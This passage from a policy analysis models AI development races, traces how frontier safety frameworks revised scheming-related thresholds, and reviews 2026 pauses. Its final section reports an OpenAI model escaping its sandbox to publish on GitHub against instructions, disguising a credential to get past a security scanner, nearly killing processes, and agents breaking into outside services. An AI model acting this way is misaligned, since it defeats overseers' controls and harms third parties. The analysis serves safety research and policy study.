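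The first to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human cognitive work) receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is careful, its chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by k. The table uses invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The first number in each pair is the payoff to developer 1.

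| Shared cost | Developer 1 | Developer 2 is careful | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| k = 1 | Races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| k = 3 | Careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| k = 3 | Races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

With a shared cost of 1, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Both end up with 5 when they could have had 6 by both being careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, each developer prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race, so each needs assurance that the other will be careful. The game changes when the shared cost, k, passes (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in this example.

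Racing remains the best response to a rival that races because, in the model, the full shared harm occurs as soon as one side accelerates. This means s is zero in the earlier condition. The assumption is pessimistic, since two reckless developers are probably more dangerous than one.

Abraham and colleagues then let the race run over many rounds, with income along the way. This version is closer to the AI business, where developers sell each model while they build the next. Let p be the chance that a round ends without anyone reaching the goal. If both developers commit to one pace for the whole race, being careful remains the best reply to a careful rival only if:

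p × (extra income per round from racing) < (1 − p) × (k − (0.5 − x)(A − B))

If the shared cost is 3 and each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, a promise to stop holds only if the extra income from racing stays below about 0.11 per round, just over 1 percent of the prize for finishing first. Modest sales from newer models can therefore break an agreement that the danger would otherwise have kept stable.

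Others argue that the danger is already large enough for cooperation. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (August 2026) sets the payoff from a mutual pause at zero and assumes that a developer that builds alone will win unless its AI causes a catastrophe. Pausing is then the better reply to a pausing rival if:

P(catastrophe) > W / (W + L)

Here W is the value of winning and L is the loss from a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a probability of 10 percent is enough. At the q of 2.5 percent used above, the catastrophe would have to be 39 times as bad, and at 0.1 percent, 999 times. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states face a similar trust problem. In their view, superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when losing control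 of it is most likely.

### How competition reduces caution by degrees

A developer can also keep some precautions and drop others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this gradual retreat. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

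A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers calculate the safety levels at which no team could gain by changing its own, and do so for teams with different amounts of information. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1:

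| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

The race becomes more dangerous as enmity between teams increases and, in most cases, as the number of teams grows. The danger falls when capability matters more relative to risk-taking (a higher μ), because a team then gains less by cutting safety.

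Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety level is its lead divided by e, and a narrow lead means little safety. This is a problem for triggers, because outsiders can check a promise only if measurements of capability are published, and developers can use the same measurements to see how close their rivals are.

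The model leaves out some reasons for restraint. In it, teams cannot agree to stop, and a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but they do not include agreements in the model.

### When losing control costs more than losing the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, drops the limit on how bad a disaster can be. It models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. Several of the researchers work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

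The outcome depends on four parameters:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the other state.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is measured against the value of a safe win, which is set at 1.
- Technological uncertainty measures how far chance, as well as capability, decides who wins.

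In the model, a state that races accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The researchers chose this figure by judgement, based on surveys with a wide range of answers. In one set of survey data, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave outcomes as bad as extinction a chance of at least 10 percent. The model also uses 15 percent for the speed that a racing state gains, though there is no particular reason for the two figures to be equal.

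Depending on the parameters, the states end up in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust each would pause if it could be sure of the other. In Subversion the leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these boundaries for the cost of losing control:

| Setting | Both race | Both pause only with trust | Both pause regardless |
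|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

In the first setting, a state that considers loss of control twice as bad as a safe win is good would pause if it trusted its rival to do the same. Without that trust, it would pause only if it considered loss of control about nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

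A company that cares only about its share price would be far below either level. On this scale, losing a winner-takes-all race is worth zero to its shareholders, and so is a disaster that destroys the company, since they cannot lose more than their investment. Losing control is therefore no worse for them than losing the race, so two equal companies would both race. Pausing can be rational for states because they have populations to lose, but it can be rational for a company only if its decision-makers count losses that do not appear in its accounts.

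Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but polls don't measure how much a government or company would give up. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, though they acknowledge that elections and other internal contests can pull policy away from the national interest. Quarterly results could have a similar effect in a company.

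### Why a developer might stop anyway

Founders could lose more than the value of their shares. A disaster that killed people could kill them and their families, and some of them say they take this possibility seriously. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. For a founder who counts such losses, D could be far more than $2 trillion. In the earlier example, a D above $40 trillion would justify stopping even at the 1 percent estimate, and someone who counted the deaths of millions could easily reach that figure.

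But a larger D strengthens the case for a pause only if s is positive. If a founder thinks that rivals are more reckless and that stopping would hand them the lead, a greater fear of disaster will make him more determined to continue. Fear of a rival's victory can also outweigh fear of the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Some founders may also hope that superintelligence will cure diseases or extend their own lives, which makes them less willing to wait.

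A developer that breaks its promise damages its reputation whether or not a disaster follows. If R is the loss from that damage, the developer stops when q × s × D + R exceeds C. At the 1 percent estimate in the example, R would have to exceed $9.5 billion. Patell and Guest call it "tying hands" when a promiser arranges to suffer a loss if it breaks its word. They warn that the loss has to exceed what even an aggressive promiser would gain by doing so.

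Anthropic's experience suggests that public criticism alone is not enough to make a developer keep its promise. After the company dropped its pledge in February 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who had believed in the policy would "probably feel pretty betrayed right now", as quoted in the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Yet the company's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. Sales might have grown even faster if the company had kept the pledge, but any loss of customers was too small to notice. Staff may have more power than customers, since a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers, but many staff own shares and would also lose money in a pause.

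Rivals can punish a broken promise too. In the RAND model, two developers can agree to be careful and threaten to race permanently if either breaks the agreement. The threat works if the race is likely to last and both developers earn more during it if both are careful than if both race. The second condition is plausible because racing is expensive. But *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible* objects that such threats depend on the race continuing. If one developer can get so far ahead that nobody can punish it, it has a reason to break the agreement just before it reaches that point.

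A developer with a comfortable lead can most easily keep its promise. In the Leuven model, s is the chance that a developer that pauses still wins against one that races. For two equal competitors in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, s is 18 percent. If the leader's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 it gives up by pausing, s rises to 62 percent. In the earlier example, at the 25 percent estimate, stopping would save an equal competitor an expected loss of about $9 billion, which is too little to make it stop. It would save the leader about $31 billion, which is enough.

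These values of s are probably too high for a full halt, because a developer that "pauses" in the model continues at a slower and safer pace. The leader may also pause while its weaker rival races. With the same lead, this happens when the harm from losing control is between 1.4 and 3.6. A larger lead raises the level of harm at which the weaker side would stop, so holding a rival back, for example by restricting its chip supply, could make it less willing to pause.

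A lead also shrinks while the leader waits. Anthropic's models passed the four-hour and eight-hour horizons less than three months apart, so a rival three months behind could catch up during even a short halt. The leader could stay ahead through a pause that it knew would be shorter than its lead, but it could not know whether its lead would outlast an open-ended pause at the prerequisites of scheming.

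## How competition shapes where thresholds are drawn

A developer that expects a pause to be expensive can write a weaker commitment instead of breaking a strong one. It can leave a capability off the list it tracks, set the threshold high, or require several conditions to be met at once. It can also require safeguards instead of a pause, judge the result itself, and relax the rule when a rival releases a similar model. Each of these choices can also have a good safety reason, so the wording of a policy rarely shows why a developer chose it.

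METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs first and have revised them several times, so readers can follow how their thresholds changed.

### Autonomy moves down the list

OpenAI's first framework, a beta from December 2023, tracked model autonomy alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and weapons of mass destruction. It called autonomy "a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement, and resource acquisition" (OpenAI, 2023), where self-exfiltration means a model copying itself out of its developer's control. A model reached the "medium" level if it could reliably chain actions together and acquire resources, or complete well-specified coding tasks. It reached "high" if it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, and "critical" if it could survive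 and replicate on its own, escape its developer's security or do AI research without people.

OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or below and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Exceeding a limit in any one category was enough to block release or further development. For long-horizon planning, this came close to a prerequisite-based pause. However, the limits applied to the score after safeguards, so OpenAI could bring a model back within them by adding safeguards, without making it less capable.

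In April 2025 OpenAI divided autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category with fixed levels. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories", for which the company studies the threat and develops tests but sets no levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it made the change because its threat models, its accounts of how the capability would lead to severe harm, were not yet mature enough.

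OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly made possible by AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count the harm as measurable, OpenAI wants a measurement that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. METR had been publishing time horizons, which measure long-range autonomy, but a long time horizon is just as useful for harmless work.

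Commentators disagreed about the change. Mowshowitz strongly disliked it, writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was emerging rapidly and belonged at the top level. AI Lab Watch wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the research categories seemed good, but worried that models would undermine safeguards unnoticed and that OpenAI had no real plan for this.

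The other two companies also moved away from autonomy as a trigger. Under Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, low-level autonomy was one of two grounds for requiring stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced its self-replication threshold with a checkpoint that leads to more testing but does not automatically require those safeguards. Google DeepMind listed autonomy as a separate risk domain in May 2024 but no longer did so in September 2025.

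Google DeepMind did, however, add the prerequisites most relevant to scheming. In February 2025 it introduced a section on deceptive alignment, which it described as the risk of "an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) sets two levels for instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about what would help to achieve a goal. A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches Level 2 when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

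The required response was weak. At Level 1, an automated monitor "may be applied" to the model's reasoning in high-stakes internal use. At Level 2, Google DeepMind said only that it was researching what to do. It called the section "illustrative only" and gave no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) keeps the definition of Level 1 almost word for word but renames it the "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level". Tracked levels cover significant harm, while the Critical Capability Levels above them cover severe harm. The change moves the prerequisites of scheming to a lower tier but attaches real obligations to them for the first time. Once a model reaches the level, the company must periodically assess its misalignment risk. It must also find the remaining risk acceptable before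 releasing the model or using it internally for sensitive work, such as automating AI research.

These conditions do not apply to further development, so the company can continue training a model that has crossed the level. It can also accept the risk without extra safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the "propensities" that would make it dangerous. This exception reduces false alarms, but it relies on assessing the model's motives, which developers cannot yet do reliably.

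Version 3.1 has no equivalent of Level 2, which described a model that monitoring could not keep in check. In the change log, the company notes that it merged misalignment with AI research into one risk domain, but it doesn't explain why it dropped the level. In September, OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, which suggests that such a level is becoming more relevant.

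### How high the levels are

The Google DeepMind level is low in one respect, because a model reaches it if the company cannot rule out a danger, even if nobody has shown that the model could escape control. In practice, though, the company decides what counts as ruling the danger out. A member of GovAI's team, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition notably vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would settle the matter, but considers the level arguably the most important of the new ones to get right.

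The thresholds for AI research are more concrete but much higher. Google DeepMind's top level requires a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. One way to reach OpenAI's critical level of self-improvement is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. By comparison, METR's central estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

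A threshold defined by results also takes effect late. Google DeepMind's lower research level requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", which the company can confirm only after the acceleration has happened. OpenAI reduces this problem by adding an earlier indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist, but a model could know its own situation and plan over several days well before reaching that level.

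### Several conditions at once

OpenAI applies a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | Autonomy | Awareness and concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Basic situational awareness when prompted; deceives in narrow scenarios |
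| 2 | Roughly equals an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Exceeds top experts on most complex projects | Awareness and stealth that monitoring cannot reliably catch |

The upper tiers require a model to be skilled at both engineering and concealment. A mediocre engineer that could evade every monitor would not clearly reach Tier 2, and neither would an expert engineer that was poor at concealment.

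If a model needs both autonomy and stealth to do severe harm, there is a good argument for pausing only when it has both, since a developer can show that it is safe by showing that it lacks one. Requiring both also reduces false alarms. Suppose two independent tests each flag a harmless model 20 percent of the time and a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. The chance that both tests flag a model is then 4 percent if it is harmless and 64 percent if it is dangerous. These rates are invented, and real tests are unlikely to be independent, but a developer that requires both conditions will generally pause less often and miss more dangerous models.

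Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment for a model with long-range autonomy only if the model also reaches the high or critical level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. Under the 2023 version, autonomy alone could block a release.

### Safeguards in place of a pause

The 2025 framework still has a rule that sounds like a pause. If a model reaches the critical level in any of the three tracked categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI can therefore end the halt through its own work. Astra was the first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced stronger safeguards for its release.

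Safeguards can be expensive too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is a large running cost, but the developer can pay it by continuing to sell the model, whereas a pause takes away that revenue.

The table compares the rule in each policy that comes closest to a pause at the prerequisites of scheming.

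| Policy | Nearest trigger | What crossing it requires | Pause on a prerequisite alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Model autonomy | No release above "medium" and no development above "high", after safeguards | Nearly |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Long-range autonomy | A safeguards report, if another category is also high | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Autonomy with concealment | No release until OpenAI accepts the remaining risk | No |
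| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Situational awareness and stealth | Possible monitoring | No |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Situational awareness and stealth | Risk assessment before release or sensitive internal use | No |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Low-level autonomy | Stronger safeguards, with a pause if they were not ready | Nearly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Catastrophic risk in general | A pause only with a significant lead over rivals | No |

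None of the current policies requires a developer to stop training because a model has the prerequisites of scheming. The two rules that came closest to requiring this are also the oldest, and neither remains in force. Google DeepMind's current rule and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could still delay a release even if the model showed no sign of misbehaviour, but only until the company found the risk acceptable.

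### Who judges the result

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to the "appropriate governance function". The GovAI writer complains that outsiders can't tell who that is, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

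Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels so that it can prepare before a model reaches them. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges it still far from the critical level, the response may include updating the alert threshold. This flexibility makes sense because an alert that fires far too early is useless. But commercial pressure would be hardest to see here, because the company can move an internal alert without publicly changing its policy.

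Some evidence suggests that developers who judge their own models do not always choose the convenient answer. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. But crossing those thresholds required it to add safeguards, which cost much less than an indefinite halt. Anthropic has admitted that costly thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare them. This suggests that a developer will judge itself less strictly when the answer could stop its business.

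OpenAI's process changed again in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to customers. Every frontier model must therefore pass a check, whether or not it has reached a particular capability. However, the company says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI's judgement of what is enough.

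### When a rival's conduct relaxes the rule

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risk has really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The company must also find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

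Google DeepMind has a similar provision for misuse. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already available.

This reasoning works fairly well for misuse, because a criminal who cannot get help from one model can turn to another, but less well for scheming. If a rival releases a model that might scheme, a second such model inside Google's systems adds to the danger, because it could attack different data and infrastructure. Google DeepMind's policy partly reflects this difference by listing rivals' models among the considerations for misuse safeguards but not for misalignment safeguards. For both risks, though, the policy lets the company treat its security as adequate if it matches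 what others apply to similar models.

These provisions can lower standards even if every developer follows them. Suppose the least careful developer releases a model with weak safeguards, and a competitor lowers its own safeguards to just above that level. A third developer can then point to two weakly protected models instead of one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit this decline, if the company counts the effect of its example on others.

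Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 the company committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its safety measures. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, in which case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the United States government to regulate. Semafor reported that under version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike the 2024 exception, this condition can excuse Anthropic from pausing even if no rival has passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

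Version 3 also gave outsiders more to examine. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, and has promised to seek external review of them under certain conditions. The GovAI writer suggests that Google DeepMind do something similar.

### Planning and self-reasoning in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists long-horizon planning and self-reasoning among the capabilities that developers must consider when they look for serious risks. Self-reasoning includes a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated. The Code thus names several prerequisites of scheming but sets no level at which a developer has to stop. Developers define their own risk tiers and decide what they will accept.

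OpenAI addresses this requirement with its loss-of-control tiers. The company calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. It will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but development and internal use can continue if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI also promises to write down why it accepted the risk and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail. A regulator could use such a record to check whether a developer had moved its threshold after a model crossed it.

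### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

All these choices assume that a developer knows which capabilities a model needs to do severe harm. Google DeepMind's researchers made that assumption explicit in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on the tests that Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and that Gemini lacked at least one.

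Six reviewers from the French organisation SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London examined this argument. Each worked about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from other safety-critical industries in which reviewers break an argument into claims and evidence and look for doubts that could overturn it. They also built counter-arguments and traced how a model used inside Google might cause harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the results.

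The reviewers praised the safety case for its clear structure and openly available tests but doubted that it had the right minimum threshold. The papers it cited showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that severe harm was impossible below "basic" awareness.

The requirement for exceptional stealth had even less support. Google DeepMind's researchers claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled their evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short analogy with human employees. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than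 four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

In both cases, one bad change passed through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed, without anyone having to hide anything. A model that could get a single harmful change accepted might therefore need much less stealth than the safety case assumed. The Knight Capital loss is a weaker example because it falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they show that one change can do great damage, but they don't show how easily a model could plan and conceal such a change.

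The reviewers also pointed out that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth are useful in products, so the developer "will be actively working to introduce" many of the capabilities that could undermine its safety case. A claim that a model is too limited to scheme will therefore not hold for long. The reviewers recommended that a safety case based on this claim state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

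The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini or had written it only as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The company may have documents that answer some of their criticisms, but without seeing them, an outsider cannot rule out that the threshold is too high. Competition gives the company little reason to look for a lower one.

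### Competition, better understanding or weak evidence

Commercial pressure is one explanation for these changes. Developers may also have learned more about the risks, or concluded that a prerequisite alone is poor evidence of danger. The reasons they have given are as follows:

| Change | Stated reason | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves long-range autonomy to a research category, 2025 | Immature threat models | Inferred |
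| OpenAI allows weaker requirements after a rival's release, 2025 | A change in the wider risk | Stated |
| Google DeepMind weighs rivals' models in misuse decisions | Little added risk from its own release | Stated |
| Google DeepMind drops Level 2, 2026 | None in the change log | Inferred |
| Anthropic ends its unconditional pause pledge, 2026 | Rivals would continue; old thresholds discouraged candour | Stated |
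| OpenAI begins to rewrite its framework, 2026 | Cyber capabilities and a security incident | Not mentioned |

The evidence that commercial pressure shaped thresholds is strongest for Anthropic, whose executives gave competition as a reason. The case that it shaped OpenAI's treatment of autonomy rests on timing. OpenAI removed autonomy as an independent barrier to release in the same spring that it listed two agent products, Operator and deep research, among its recent launches. A barrier based on autonomy would have threatened such products. But the timing is weak evidence, because OpenAI would also have learned more from these products about what autonomous models do.

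Commercial pressure does not fully explain where companies draw thresholds. OpenAI kept a halt on development for extreme cyber and self-improvement capabilities, although both are valuable to it. Google DeepMind's 2026 revision added obligations for situational awareness and raised its security standard for misuse risks. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) attribute the company's earlier revision to research, expert advice and lessons from using previous versions. According to a note added in April 2026, the tracked levels will help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. A company concerned only with cost would have little reason to add such levels.

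Flynn and her colleagues also show how easily a prerequisite for deception can be mistaken for a sign of bad behaviour. They describe the instrumental reasoning levels as marking when a model "starts to think deceptively", but the levels measure only whether it could get around oversight. A developer that distinguishes the two has a respectable reason to prefer monitoring to a pause, since most models that reach the level may have no hidden goal. OpenAI follows this logic in its August 2026 post, which calls for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting its framework.

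Weak evidence can explain why developers chose safeguards over pauses, but not why a rule should depend on what rivals do, because a prerequisite is equally strong evidence whether or not a competitor has the same capability. A developer whose policy relaxes because of a rival is either reasoning that its own restraint would achieve little or protecting its position, and the policy's text alone doesn't show which.

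A developer's response to a rule that binds everyone could help show whether competition is what keeps it from pausing. If it supported a legal pause at a threshold it refuses to adopt alone, competition would probably be the obstacle. If it opposed the legal pause too, it might doubt the threshold or not want to stop. Google DeepMind has taken a position of the first kind on security, recommending exceptional protection for models that can automate AI research but emphasising that the whole field must adopt it. It has made no comparable recommendation to pause at situational awareness and stealth.

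## What stopped or slowed AI developers in 2026

No current policy obliges a developer to stop training at the prerequisites of scheming, and competition gives developers reasons to continue. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed work on their most capable models several times in 2026. Several of these halts affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards success. The main cases were:

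| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Not disclosed | Incidents during that use |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | A break-in by its agents |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The break-in and Astra's cyber capability |
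| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work below a new security standard | Varied by task | Astra's cyber capability |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by its models |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days at most | An agent that reached the internet |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not disclosed | Unauthorised behaviour |
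| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Unfinished security and alignment work |

### The long-horizon model that OpenAI suspended

By May 2026 OpenAI had an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company allowed limited internal use under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the persistence that made the model good at open-ended problems also led it to do things nobody had approved. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying instead of stopping and returning to the user as earlier models had, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox.

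In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and to post the results only on Slack. The evaluation was based on a public contest that asks entrants to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed the contest's instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its training method on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, cited the method. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to restrain a model like this, which can give research away to competitors.

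In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not block it. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught these failures either.

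OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model not to take unapproved actions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and can pause the work. The user then reviews what happened and may let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

Some of the trouble arose because OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The model stayed aligned for longer after the company trained it to remember them. Customers would want that improvement too, so making the model safer in this way also made it a better product. Forgetting doesn't explain the scanner episode, though, because the model knew the scanner was there and deliberately worked around it.

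To check the new monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company rated every miss as low severity. That rating seems too mild for at least one miss, a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop in its computing environment. The command did no harm only because it timed out. The reruns were also an imperfect test because a model does not always repeat the same misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention several weeks later. It did not disclose the length or cost of the suspension, so outsiders cannot tell which rival releases it coincided with.

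A prerequisite-based pause would have stopped this model before any of the incidents, because it was built for long-horizon planning. The pause would also have kept the model out of use for as long as it could plan that well. OpenAI instead kept the capability and added supervision. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer has to learn from limited use and be ready to pull back. This is a good argument when early failures are small and visible, as these were. It is weaker for scheming, since a scheming model would not tell its user how it was evading a scanner. OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model can learn to hide its intent if training penalises it for what a monitor sees in its reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also mentions this risk.

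Supervision also has to cover every place where the model works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account, the company shut down the service that ran code for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI later said its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every run that used tools.

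The monitor is also under commercial pressure. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt legitimate work less often. The company says it did this without weakening the safeguards. But users notice false alarms much sooner than missed problems, so a developer will hear more complaints about a strict monitor than about a lax one.

### The summer halt

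Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with possible internet access. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided task by task what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

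On 7 August, OpenAI announced a second reason for caution in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had told the White House it planned to delay the release.

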